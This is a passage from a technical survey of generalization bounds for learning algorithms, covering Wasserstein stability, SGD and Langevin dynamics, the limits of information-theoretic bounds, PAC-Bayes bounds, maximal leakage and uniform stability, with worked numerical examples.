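For a fixed sample and J, both terms average the function w ↦ ℓ(w,Z_J), the first over P_{W|S∖Z_J} and the second over P_{W|S}. By duality, they differ by at most L·W_1(P_{W|S∖Z_J}, P_{W|S}). Averaging over samples and J gives the bound.

Raginsky and co-authors introduced stability measures of this kind in 2016. In 2021, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues extended the bound from one example to random subsets and allowed conditioning on a source of randomness in the algorithm, such as the order of the training batches. They also showed that the leave-one-out distance is at least the per-example distance and at most twice the full-sample distance.

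The bound is easy to use because W_1 is at most the average distance under any coupling. We can run the algorithm on both samples with the same random seed, which gives

|E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ L·E‖W − W′‖.

The average generalization gap is at most L times the average distance the output moves when we replace one training example. For a deterministic algorithm, this bound equals the leave-one-out bound.

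Bousquet and Elisseeff's older notion of uniform stability (2002) is stricter than the Wasserstein version. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the average loss on every test point by at most ε. The expected gap is then at most ε, and this worst-case condition also leads to high-probability bounds. The Wasserstein version averages over samples, so a few unlikely samples on which the output changes a lot add little to it.

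### Strongly convex losses

Suppose the algorithm returns the exact minimizer of an empirical risk that is λ-strongly convex, so at distance r from the minimizer the risk exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)·r². Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss ensures this.

Let W minimize the empirical risk on S, and let W′ minimize it on S′, which differs from S only in having Z′ in place of Z_J. Strong convexity gives two inequalities:

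R̂(W′,S) − R̂(W,S) ≥ (λ/2)‖W − W′‖² and R̂(W,S′) − R̂(W′,S′) ≥ (λ/2)‖W − W′‖².

Add them. On the left, the n − 1 shared examples cancel, and so does the penalty. What remains is 1/n times the difference of two losses at W′ minus the same difference at W, which is at most (2L/n)‖W − W′‖. Hence λ‖W − W′‖² ≤ (2L/n)‖W − W′‖, and so

‖W − W′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn) and |E[gen(W,S)]| ≤ 2L²/(λn).

The gap is at most 0.002 for L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. L only has to cover the part of the loss that depends on the example, because the penalty cancels.

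We can check this on a case where the exact gap is known. Let the examples be random points on a circle of radius 1, with loss −⟨w,z⟩ + (λ/2)‖w‖². The minimizer is the sample mean divided by λ, and the true gap is 1/(λn), which is 0.001 here. The leave-one-out Wasserstein bound is 0.0013, and the worst-case bound is 0.002. The mutual information I(W;S) is infinite, as it is for the plain sample mean.

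The same limit holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes small steps of size η along the gradient for one random example at a time. Assume that each example's loss is λ-strongly convex with a Lipschitz gradient, that η is small enough, and that both runs pick examples in the same order. A step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − ηλ. With probability 1/n the runs reach the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηL. The average distance d_t after t steps therefore satisfies

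d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηλ)·d_t + 2ηL/n.

The distance starts at zero and never exceeds 2L/(λn), however long training lasts. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, gradient steps are not guaranteed to shrink the distance, and the bound 2ηLT/n grows with the number of steps T.

*Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) seeks bounds that do not grow with T for a wider range of losses. It assumes that the training loss has a Lipschitz gradient and some form of convexity. The weakest form, dissipativity, only requires the gradient steps to push the weights inward when they are far from the origin. The paper measures generalization on a separate surrogate loss, which must be Lipschitz.

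### Gradient descent and infinite-dimensional trouble

Noise or rounding can make an infinite mutual information finite, so the circle example alone does not rule out information bounds. Stronger evidence comes from stochastic convex optimization, where the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in w, the weights lie in a ball of radius R, and the aim is a small population risk. Here Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, compare information bounds with a stability result for gradient descent. When the algorithm takes T steps of size η on the whole empirical risk, that result limits the average gap to

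4L²·(η√T + ηT/n).

With T = n² and η = R/(L·n^1.5), the bound is 8LR/√n, or 0.08 for LR = 1 and n = 10,000, and the number of weights does not appear in it. The proof bounds how far the final weights move when one example changes, so the same upper limit holds for the leave-one-out Wasserstein bound.

The paper first adapts the information bounds to this setting, where the loss need not be sub-Gaussian. It shows that the gap is at most LR·√(2·I(W;S)/n), which matches Zhang and colleagues' bound for hypotheses within 2R of each other, the diameter of the ball. The doubled-sample version is LR·√(8·I(W;U|S̃)/n). For one algorithm, the true gap is within a factor of 2 of both bounds, so neither can be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

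They fail, however, for gradient descent on a simple problem. Let each example be a random standard basis vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, in d = 2n² dimensions. The loss is −⟨w,z⟩ and the weights lie in the unit ball. Starting from zero, n² steps of size 1/n^1.5 produce weights of about 1/√n on the coordinates that occur in the sample of n examples and zero on all others. The loss is about −1/√n on a training example and almost always 0 on a fresh one, so the generalization gap is about 1/√n.

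Anyone who sees the weights and a pair of candidate examples can tell which one was in the training sample, because its coordinate has a nonzero weight. The conditional information is therefore close to its maximum of n·log 2 nats. Looking at one example at a time does not help, because each coin is visible on its own. Replacing the weights with the losses they produce on the 2n examples (the "evaluated" version) does not help either, because the loss is nonzero on the training example and almost always zero on the other.

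The table gives the values for n = 10,000 and 200 million weights. The loss lies between −1 and 1, so a bound above 2 is vacuous.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True gap | 0.010 |
| Leave-one-out Wasserstein | 0.014 |
| Doubled sample (whole, per example or evaluated) | 2.4 |
| Per-example mutual information | 4.5 |
| Full-sample mutual information | 4.7 |

The Wasserstein bound remains useful because replacing one example moves two coordinates of the weights by 0.01 each, a distance of 0.014. The information bounds fail at the step from W_1 to total variation, because the old and new weights are two different points and their total variation distance is 1 no matter how close they are.

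A common remedy is to analyze a noisy copy of the algorithm. We add Gaussian noise to the final weights, bound the gap of the noisy version, and add to that bound the change in loss that the noise causes. Haghifam and colleagues construct a second problem in which no noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

In this problem the n training examples are strings of d fair coin flips, with d = 1.5·n²·2ⁿ. With high probability, between n² and 2n² coordinates are 0 in every training example. The loss includes a term that pushes the weights on these coordinates away from zero, and another that holds the rest near zero. The final weights therefore reveal which coordinates are 0 throughout the sample, and any candidate with a 1 in one of them cannot have been a training example. To hide this pattern, the noise on each coordinate would need to be about as large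 as the weights there. But noise adds up across the d coordinates, and anything above about 1/√d per coordinate already changes the loss by a constant amount.

For n = 100, the problem has about 2·10³⁴ weights, far more than any real model. The telltale coordinates have size 0.0004, while the noise cannot exceed roughly 10⁻¹⁷. The construction settles what such bounds can prove for every convex problem. The paper also shows that, when the prior is the marginal P_W, the classical PAC-Bayes bound and a doubled-sample version of it are vacuous here with constant probability. It leaves open whether a different prior would give a better bound and how small d can be.

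### Lower bounds for every accurate algorithm

Haghifam and colleagues' result does not rule out another algorithm that learns equally well while revealing less about its training data. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, mostly rules this out when mutual information is the measure. The examples are vectors with coordinates ±1/√d, each drawn with its own unknown bias, and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖² on the unit ball. To do well, an algorithm has to estimate the d biases.

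The proof uses the fingerprinting lemma from research on privacy attacks, which shows that an estimate tracking a coin's unknown bias must correlate with the flips it was computed from. A second lemma uses correlation to bound mutual information from below. If X lies in [−1,1] with mean zero, E[Y²] ≤ 1 and E[XY] = β, then I(X;Y) ≥ β⁴/8. Summing over coordinates shows that, for some choice of biases, an algorithm within ε of the smallest population risk has I(W;S) of at least order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The sum of the per-example terms I(W;Z_i) has the same lower bound.

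Yet the average gap in this problem is at most 2/√n, or 0.02 for n = 10,000, whatever the algorithm and the dimension, because the gap of any w in the unit ball is twice the inner product of w with the error of the sample mean. If the algorithm returns the sample mean and all coins are fair, the average gap is 0.0002. The leave-one-out argument gives 0.0008, since changing one example moves the output by at most 2/n and the loss has slope at most 4. With 10,000 coordinates, the mutual information is about 53,000 nats, so Xu and Raginsky's bound is 6.5, although the loss never exceeds 4.

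The general lower limit is much weaker than this example suggests. For an algorithm with the best possible rate, ε of order 1/√n, it shows only that the information bound is at least about √d/n^2.25. With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, that exceeds 1 only beyond 10¹⁸ weights. Livni reports a sharper result for algorithms that nearly minimize the empirical risk, where the information bound is at best of order √(d/n). Uniform convergence already gives this rate for any Lipschitz problem.

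Livni left the doubled-sample case open, noting that an algorithm could train on a random √n of its examples and obtain a dimension-free bound of order n^−¼. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) resolved it. For every learner with excess error ε, there are convex Lipschitz problems on which the conditional information is at least of order 1/ε², or 1/ε under strong convexity. At the best achievable errors, 1/√n and 1/n respectively, both lower bounds are of order n, the largest order possible for conditional information. The paper also constructs an adversary that identifies a significant fraction of the training examples in certain problems, so some convex problems cannot be learned well without memorizing data.

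Two later papers keep the information measure but apply it to something different. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) observes that these counterexamples need a dimension that grows quickly with n, in one case faster than n⁴. It randomly projects the weights onto a space of much lower dimension, rounds them, bounds the information in the result, and adds the error from this compression. The resulting bound is meaningful on the counterexamples. The other paper, discussed below, is mainly about SGD on neural networks.

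### Noise at every step

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t·(average gradient on batch t) + σ_t·(standard Gaussian noise).

The 2024 monograph by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues traces how successive papers bounded its gap. The first analysis, by Pensia and co-authors, has three steps.

1. The last iterate cannot contain more information about S than the whole path W_0, …, W_T does.
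2. By the chain rule, the information in the path is the sum of what each step adds, given the weights before it.
3. Each step sends a signal of length at most η_t·L through Gaussian noise, which conveys at most η_t²L²/(2σ_t²) nats.

With step sizes η_t = 1/t and noise variance σ_t² = η_t, the information is at most (L²/2)·Σ 1/t, which grows like log T. If L = 1, the loss lies in [0,1], and training makes ten passes over 10,000 examples in batches of 100, then T is 1,000 steps, the information is at most 3.7 nats, and the bound on the expected generalization gap is 0.014.

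The number of weights no longer appears in the bound, but it still matters. Over those 1,000 steps, the gradients can move the weights by at most 7.5 in total, while the accumulated noise has length 270 if there are 10,000 weights. Livni argues more generally that the noise has to grow with the dimension to keep information bounds useful, and that this increases the empirical risk.

Bu and colleagues improved the analysis by fixing the order of the batches. Example i then affects only the steps whose batches contain it, so the bound on I(W_T;Z_i) adds one term per pass instead of one per step. After k passes, the resulting bound on the generalization gap scales as √(log k/n), compared with √(log T/n) after T steps in the analysis by Pensia and co-authors.

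Negrea and co-authors moved to the leave-one-out setting. They compare each SGLD step with a guess that knows every example except Z_J and puts the average gradient of the others in its place. Both steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so the relative entropy depends only on the distance between their means. For batches of b examples and a loss in [0,1], the monograph gives

E[gen(W,S)] ≤ (1/(√2·b))·E√(Σ (η_t²/σ_t²)·‖Γ_t‖²),

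where the sum covers the steps that use Z_J, and Γ_t is the gradient for Z_J minus the average gradient for the rest. Even if we only know that ‖Γ_t‖ ≤ 2L, the bound for the setting above is about 0.0035. Measured values of Γ_t are often much smaller than the gradients themselves.

Total variation tightens this bound where the relative entropy is large. Suppose the relative entropy is 50 nats for the 1% of examples with a strong influence and 0.0001 nats for the rest. The Pinsker terms then average 0.057. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues cap each term at 1 with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which lowers the average to 0.017.

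The doubled sample allows a similar cap on each step's contribution to the bound. The guess can depend on both candidates in the pair, but not on the coin that decides which one is used for training. Haghifam and co-authors averaged the two possible gradients, weighting them by the current odds that each candidate is the real training example. Earlier weights give evidence about the coin, so the odds become more accurate and later steps contribute less. In the monograph, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace the averaged step with a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each candidate. While the odds are even, a step then contributes at most log 2 nats however large the gradients are, whereas the contribution of the averaged step grows with the squared difference between the gradients.

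### Noise that exists only in the proof

The step-by-step argument fails for ordinary SGD because SGD adds no noise. In 2021, Neu and co-authors fixed this with virtual noise, which is added only in the proof, to a copy of the algorithm's path. The resulting bound has two parts. The first is the information in the noisy copy, which falls as the noise grows. The second is the change in loss between the copy and the real weights, which rises with the noise and with the curvature of the loss.

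Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, tested Wang and Mao's improved bound of this type on a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. As they reduced the batch size, the measured gap fell but the bound rose. The information part of the bound caused the mismatch, because it adds up gradient variance along the whole training path. It does not reflect that SGD with small batches tends to reach flat minima, where the loss changes little around the final weights.

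Earlier bounds used one noise covariance for every run of the algorithm. Peng and colleagues instead choose the noise after each run. They let the virtual perturbation depend on everything in the run, including the data, the final weights and the curvature there, and call the result an "omniscient trajectory". Minimizing the bound for each run and then averaging never gives a larger value than minimizing once for the average. The assumptions are mild. The loss must be sub-Gaussian, and the updates may include momentum or adaptive step sizes.

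The bound is small when the final weights vary between training runs mostly along flat directions of the loss. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it tracks the measured generalization gap as the batch size changes, and exceeds it by only "a few percentages" across hyperparameters. For gradient descent on convex Lipschitz problems, it shrinks like 1/√n, while the earlier information bounds stay constant. Accurate learners may have to memorize, but they can lie close to a hypothetical learner that memorizes little. The bound is more useful for explaining generalization than for certifying it, because computing it requires the curvature of the population loss and the spread of the weights over several independently trained models.

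For smooth losses, flatness can also tighten the leave-one-out bound directly, without any virtual noise. If the gradient of the loss is β-Lipschitz in w, a second-order expansion around W gives

E[gen(W,S)] ≤ E[‖∇ℓ(W,Z_J)‖·‖W − W′‖ + (β/2)·‖W − W′‖²].

This bound does not use a global Lipschitz constant L. If the model fits its training examples so well that their gradients vanish, only the squared-distance term remains. A distance of 0.01 with β = 10 then contributes 0.0005, compared with 0.01 under a Lipschitz bound with L = 1.

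Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, restricts the virtual noise more than Peng and colleagues do. The noise covariance at each step may depend on past weights, batches and gradients, but not on current or future randomness. Given the past, the noise is still Gaussian, so the one-step calculation still works. The covariance can therefore be based on the running gradient averages that optimizers such as Adam keep.

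The bound again assumes a sub-Gaussian loss and uses smoothness to control how the noise affects the final loss. It adds up how far each batch gradient is from the population gradient, how much the population gradient changes under the accumulated noise, and how sensitive the final loss is. Because the run's past depends on the data, the reference distribution cannot depend on the covariance that the run produced, so the proof adds the relative entropy between the actual and reference Gaussians.

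This term can be large. If the two variances differ by 10% in each of 10,000 weights, it is about 23 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps with 10,000 examples, this alone pushes the bound for a loss in [0,1] above 1. The term vanishes when the covariance is fixed in advance, public, or computable from the earlier part of the noisy path. The paper's numerical section is an optional diagnostic that tracks proxies for the terms of the bound, so it has no counterpart to the CIFAR-10 comparison.

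### Sensitivity first, probability afterwards

In the strongly convex example, probability entered only at the end, because the limit on ‖W − W′‖ holds for any two samples that differ in one example. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) builds a theory this way. Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify the assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution. They instead bound a model's error on one concrete dataset by its error on another plus a term for how dissimilar the two datasets are.

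One theorem generalizes the strongly convex calculation. Suppose that, near its minimizers, the in-sample loss exceeds its minimum by at least c times the squared distance to the nearest one. Let κ be the largest slope, in that region, of the difference between out-of-sample and in-sample loss. Then every nearby minimizer of the out-of-sample loss lies within κ/c of an in-sample minimizer. In the strongly convex case, with datasets that differ in one example, κ is at most 2L/n and c is λ/2, so the distance is at most 4L/(λn). This is twice the earlier limit because the theorem uses the growth of only one of the two losses.

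Their result for support vector machines is more striking. A hard-margin support vector machine returns the linear classifier f of smallest norm that satisfies y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example, where y is the label, 1 or −1. Leave out example i, retrain, and let h_i be the amount by which the new classifier falls short of 1 on that example. If no input is longer than R, then

(1/n) Σ h_i ≤ R²·‖f_S‖²/n.

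The proof uses the Lagrange multipliers β_i of the constraints. Removing example i causes a shortfall of at most R²·β_i, and the multipliers sum to ‖f_S‖². Examples far from the boundary have β_i = 0, so removing them changes nothing.

So far the data can be arbitrary. A misclassified point has a shortfall of at least 1, so if the examples are independent, the probability that the classifier misclassifies a fresh example is at most about R²B²/n, where B is an upper bound on the norm of f_S. With R = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.01. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already published the argument in 1974, though they assumed independent examples from the start.

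A third result bounds the error of the smallest-norm model that fits the data exactly. Its squared error on one new example is at most R² times the increase in squared norm needed to fit that example too. As the sample grows, these increases add up to at most ‖f*‖², where f* is a model that fits all data. So if the examples are independent, the expected error is at most R²·‖f*‖²/n for at least one sample size up to n.

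Raginsky and Recht note that PAC-Bayes bounds have no such straightforward deterministic version, and neither do uniform convergence bounds that use the symmetry between training and fresh examples. In the proof of the classical PAC-Bayes bound, the change of measure holds for every sample, but the exponential moment ξ(S) is small only on average over samples. The proof therefore has to use probability before it reaches any useful statement about the posterior.

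## Why a bound on the average gap says little about one sample

The PAC-Bayes proof uses probability early, so its guarantee applies to the sample at hand, unlike the expected bounds. Amit and colleagues list three advantages of PAC-Bayes over the expected Wasserstein and total variation bounds. First, the guarantee holds with high probability over the sample, not just on average. Second, it applies to the posterior learned from this sample, while an expected bound averages over all the posteriors the algorithm could produce. Third, the reference distribution can be any distribution chosen independently of the sample, while the expected bounds use a specific one, usually the marginal P_W.

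The freedom to choose the reference matters less than it seems. In a mutual-information bound, any fixed prior P can replace P_W, because the average KL to P is never below I(W;S). In the full-sample Wasserstein bound, the same replacement doubles the constant. If W′ is drawn from P independently of the sample, its average gap is zero. The gap is 2L-Lipschitz in w because the population and empirical risks are each L-Lipschitz, so E[gen(W,S)] ≤ 2L·E[W_1(P_{W|S},P)].

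The other two advantages concern what we can compute. After training, we can compute the right-hand side of a PAC-Bayes bound, and the KL has a closed formula when the posterior and prior are Gaussian. We can therefore add the bound to the empirical risk and train Q to minimize the sum. A distance such as W_1(P_{W|Z_i}, P_W) depends on distributions that average over datasets we do not have. Some expected bounds, such as 2L²/(λn) for strongly convex losses, need no data, but we still cannot use them to choose an algorithm based on the sample.

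For each of the 1,000 random classifiers, the algorithm that always returns that classifier, whatever the data, has an expected generalization bound of zero. If we look at the 100 examples and then pick the algorithm whose classifier makes the fewest errors, the average gap is about 0.16. This selection procedure is a new algorithm, so the earlier bounds do not cover it. A PAC-Bayes bound still applies, because it holds for all posteriors at once.

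### An algorithm that ignores its data

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest a shortcut from an expected bound to a statement about single runs. Let B be their per-example Wasserstein bound. They apply Markov's inequality and conclude that, for every β between 0 and 1,

P(gen(W,S) ≥ B/β) ≤ β.

They add that this is not a high-probability bound, since it grows like 1/β. The inequality is also false as stated. Markov's inequality applies only to nonnegative variables, and the gap is negative on many samples.

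Suppose an algorithm always returns the same w, and the loss of w on each example is a fair coin flip. The hypothesis does not depend on the data, so every distance in the bound is zero and B = 0. If the inequality held, the probability of a gap of zero or more would be as small as we like. But with n = 100, the gap is at least zero on 54% of samples and at least 0.05 on 18%.

For this problem, the classical PAC-Bayes bound on the gap with Q = P and δ = 0.05 is 0.196. The bound is valid but loose, since the gap exceeds 0.196 on only about 4 samples in 100,000. Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed hypothesis gives a bound of 0.122, and the smallest bound that holds with probability at least 95% is 0.08. Most of the difference between 0.196 and 0.122 comes from the log n term in the PAC-Bayes bound.

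An expected bound leaves out sampling noise because the noise averages to zero, while a PAC-Bayes bound always includes it, even for an algorithm that learns nothing. Sampling noise is often much larger than the average gap. If an algorithm outputs the mean of 10,000 standard Gaussian examples and the loss is absolute error, the standard deviation of the gap across samples is 0.006, about 75 times the average gap.

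The inequality can still fail after adding a noise term. Suppose that examples come uniformly from a set of 10¹² items, and that a hypothesis is any table assigning a loss of 0 or 1 to each item. The algorithm flips a fair coin and returns a random table with loss 0 on every training example if it lands heads, or loss 1 on every training example if it lands tails. The population risk is about 1/2 either way, so the gap is about 1/2 on heads and −1/2 on tails.

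Conditioning on one training example leaves the table equally likely to assign it 0 or 1, and barely changes the distribution of the rest of the table. For n = 100, the per-example total variation bound on the average gap is below 0.0001, which is correct because the average gap is zero. But half of all runs end with a gap of about 1/2, and larger samples do not help if the set of items grows with them.

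The full-sample distance does allow a repair. For a fixed sample, replacing P_{W|S} with P_W changes the average gap by at most 2L·W_1(P_{W|S},P_W). The gap of P_W itself is pure sampling noise, and W_1 is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it. For a loss in [0,1], with probability at least 1 − β − δ,

gen(P_{W|S},S) ≤ (2L/β)·E[W_1(P_{W|S},P_W)] + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The result is rarely useful. In the sample mean example, with β = 0.025, the Wasserstein term alone is about 0.9.

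### Bounding the size of the gap

Xu and Raginsky bound the expected absolute gap, E|gen(W,S)|, by √(2σ²(I(W;S) + log 2)/n). By Markov's inequality, the probability that |gen(W,S)| exceeds this bound divided by β is at most β.

They improve on this with a "monitor" argument adapted from earlier work on differential privacy. Run the algorithm on m independent samples, and let a monitor report the run with the largest absolute gap. Its report depends on the m samples through at most m·I(W;S) nats from the runs, plus log(2m) nats for the choice of run and the sign of the gap. So the average size of the reported gap is at most √(2σ²(m·I(W;S) + log(2m))/n). If a single run had a gap above α with probability β, then among m = 1/β runs at least one would probably exceed α, and the reported gap would average at least α/2. Hence, with probability at least 1 − β,

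|gen(W,S)| ≤ √(8σ²(I(W;S)/β + log(2/β))/n).

In the monitor bound, the information term has a factor of 1/√β instead of 1/β, and the noise term grows only logarithmically in 1/β. For n = 10,000, a loss in [0,1], 10 nats of information and β = 0.05, the monitor bound is 0.20, while Markov's inequality alone gives 0.46.

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, reach the same dependence on β more directly, for classification with the 0-1 loss. Let E be the event that the gap exceeds ε in absolute value, with probability p for the actual pair (W,S) and q for an independent pair. As in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, I(W;S) is at least the relative entropy between coins with heads probabilities p and q. In bits, that is at least p·log₂(1/q) − 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives q ≤ 2exp(−2nε²), and rearranging gives

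P(|gen(W,S)| > ε) < (I(W;S) + 1)/(2nε² − 1).

For the same numbers, 10 nats are 14.4 bits and the limit on the gap is 0.12.

Bounding higher moments of the gap would in principle weaken the dependence on β, since a bound on the k-th moment gives a factor of β^(−1/k). *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Moments of the Generalization Error of Learning Algorithms* (2021) uses this approach to derive high-probability bounds. However, a bound on mutual information alone cannot give a logarithmic dependence on 1/β.

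### Rare failures cost little information

Bassily and colleagues prove this with an explicit algorithm. The examples come uniformly from a very large set, and the correct label is always 1. The algorithm fixes in advance about 4·2ⁿ/n subsets, each containing half of the set. If one of these subsets contains the whole training sample, the algorithm returns the classifier that is right on that subset and wrong everywhere else. Otherwise, it returns the classifier that always answers 1, which makes no errors.

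The sample falls inside a subset with probability between 1/n and 4/n. When it does, the empirical risk is 0 and the population risk is at least 1/2. The choice of subset can then reveal roughly n bits about the sample, but because this happens with probability at most 4/n, the average information is only about 4 bits.

When n = 10,000 and I(W;S) is 4 bits (2.8 nats), a bound of the form √((I(W;S) + log(1/δ))/(2n)) would limit the gap to about 0.024 at a failure probability δ just below 1/10,000. The actual gap is 1/2 with probability at least 1/10,000, so the bound cannot hold. Adding constants in front of the terms would not fix this, because the bound would still shrink to zero as n grows.

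The PAC-Bayes bound works well for the same algorithm because it uses the KL of the observed posterior, whereas an average over samples would hide the cases in which the bound should be large. With the prior P_W, the KL on an ordinary sample is below 0.001 nats, and the classical bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.025. On a bad sample, the KL is at least n·log 2, or 6,931 nats, and the bound is 0.59, which is above the gap of 0.5.

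We can also change the algorithm by running it on several disjoint parts of the data and keeping the hypothesis that does best on a held-out part. This procedure fails badly only if nearly all the runs do. Bassily and colleagues mention such confidence boosting, but the guarantee applies to the modified algorithm, not the original.

### Taking the worst case over samples

A measure of dependence that takes a maximum over samples cannot average a rare failure away. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, study several such measures. The simplest is maximal leakage. For finite sets of samples and hypotheses it is

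ℒ(S→W) = log Σ_w max_s P_{W|S}(w|s).

Let E_w be the set of samples on which hypothesis w has a gap above ε. The probability that the algorithm lands in this event is Σ_w Σ_{s∈E_w} P(s)·P_{W|S}(w|s). Replacing P_{W|S}(w|s) by its maximum over s can only increase the sum, and what remains is at most exp(ℒ) times the largest probability of any single E_w. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a loss in [0,1], that probability is at most exp(−2nε²). So, with probability at least 1 − δ,

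gen(W,S) ≤ √((ℒ(S→W) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

This bound holds for a single draw and depends on δ only through log(1/δ). For n = 10,000 and a leakage of 10 nats, it is 0.025 at δ = 0.05 and 0.032 at δ = 0.00005.

For a deterministic algorithm, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce. For the 1,000 random classifiers and 100 examples, this gives a bound of 0.22, the same as the union bound with a uniform prior. For the rare-failure algorithm, the leakage is about 6,900 nats, even though the mutual information is below 3.

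Leakage is always at least as large as the mutual information and often much larger. Suppose an algorithm averages 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. The mutual information is at most 0.11 nats. The leakage is log(1 + 1/(0.01·√(2π))), or 3.7 nats, if the average can take any value between 0 and 1. With 1,000 coordinates and independent noise on each, the leakage becomes 3,700 nats. If the averages were unbounded, it would be infinite.

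Sibson's mutual information of order α lies between the two. It tends to I(W;S) as α falls to 1 and to the maximal leakage as α goes to infinity. The same argument with Hölder's inequality in place of the maximum gives

gen(W,S) ≤ √((I_α(S,W) + (α/(α−1))·log(1/δ))/(2n)).

Every order α above 1 therefore gives a bound that depends logarithmically on the confidence parameter. The factor on the confidence term is 2 at α = 2 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. This fits the finding that mutual information, the case α = 1, gives no logarithmic dependence.

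### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability also takes a worst case, but over pairs of samples that differ in one example. Let γ be the stability parameter, which also limits the average gap. For a loss in [0,1], the gap itself changes by at most 2γ + 1/n when we replace one example, and McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of this kind, gives

gen(W,S) ≤ γ + (2nγ + 1)·√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

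with probability at least 1 − δ. The dependence on δ is good, but γ appears with a factor of √n. If γ is about 1/√n, the bound does not shrink as n grows.

Removing that factor completely took 24 years. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) recounts the steps, including two by Feldman and Vondrák and one in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019). The table drops the constants and uses δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.002, the limit from the strongly convex example with n = 10,000. Every bound also has a sampling term of order √(log(1/δ)/n), which is 0.017 here.

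| Bound | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ·√(n·log(1/δ)) | 0.35 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γ·log(1/δ)) | 0.077 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ·log n·log(n/δ) | 0.22 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ·log n·log(1/δ) | 0.055 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ·log(1/δ) | 0.006 |

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen divide the gap into a part that comes from each example alone, which behaves like ordinary sampling noise, and a part that comes from interactions between examples. They bound an exponential moment of the interaction part without splitting the sample into blocks at many scales, the step that had produced the log n.

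Their explicit constants are large. For a loss in [0,1], the p-th moment bound is 33pγ + √(2p/n), and turning it into a tail bound multiplies it by e. At γ = 0.002 and n = 10,000, the result is 0.60, while McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.50. With a million examples and the same convexity, γ falls to 0.00002 and the tail bound becomes 0.012, smaller than McDiarmid's 0.050.

Uniform stability alone cannot give a better rate. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) showed that the gap can be of order γ + 1/√n, but did not settle how the gap depends on δ when δ is small. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a single learning problem in which, for every p from 1 to a constant times n, the gap reaches the order of min{1, γp + √(p/n)} with probability at least exp(−p).

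The learner uses exponentially many random ±1 features and ignores a feature unless its sum over the training sample passes a high threshold. Above the threshold, replacing one training example raises the feature's weight by at most γ. On rare samples, one feature's sum exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. That feature is then positive on at least five-eighths of the training examples but only half of fresh ones, which creates a gap of order γp. Proving a smaller tail for a particular optimizer therefore requires using more than γ, such as the curvature of its loss.

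A bound on Wasserstein distance can also give a logarithmic tail through uniform stability. If W_1(P_{W|S}, P_{W|S′}) is at most Δ for every pair of samples that differ in one example, and the loss is L-Lipschitz in w, then by duality the posterior-average loss is LΔ-uniformly stable. The leave-one-out Wasserstein bound uses an average over samples instead of the maximum, so it does not give this tail.

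A differentially private algorithm, whose output is guaranteed to reveal little about any one person's data, satisfies both kinds of worst-case condition. Under pure differential privacy with parameter η, replacing one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(η). Any two samples differ in at most n examples, so the maximal leakage is at most ηn. With η = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the leakage is at most 100 nats, and the single-draw bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.072. Privacy also implies uniform stability of the posterior-average loss with γ at most exp(η) − 1, so the average gap is at most about 0.01.

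### From a tail back to an average

Going from a high-probability bound to an expected one costs very little. Start from the PAC-Bayes bound that is linear in the gap, for a fixed λ and a fixed prior P. Let X = λ·gen(Q,S) − KL(Q‖P) − λ²/(8n), where Q = P_{W|S}. The bound says that X exceeds log(1/δ) with probability at most δ, for every δ. In other words, P(X > t) ≤ exp(−t) for every t ≥ 0. Integrating this tail shows that the average of X is at most 1. Now take P = P_W, so that the average KL is I(W;S), and choose the best λ, as in the mutual-information proof:

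E[gen(W,S)] ≤ √((I(W;S) + 1)/(2n)).

This is Xu and Raginsky's bound with one nat added to the mutual information. With 10 nats of mutual information and n = 10,000, it is 0.0235 instead of 0.0224. The argument needs the PAC-Bayes bound to hold at every δ with the same λ and prior. For a loss in [0,1], a PAC-Bayes bound at a single δ only bounds the expected gap by the average of its right-hand side plus δ, and at δ = 0.05 the added 0.05 would be the larger term.

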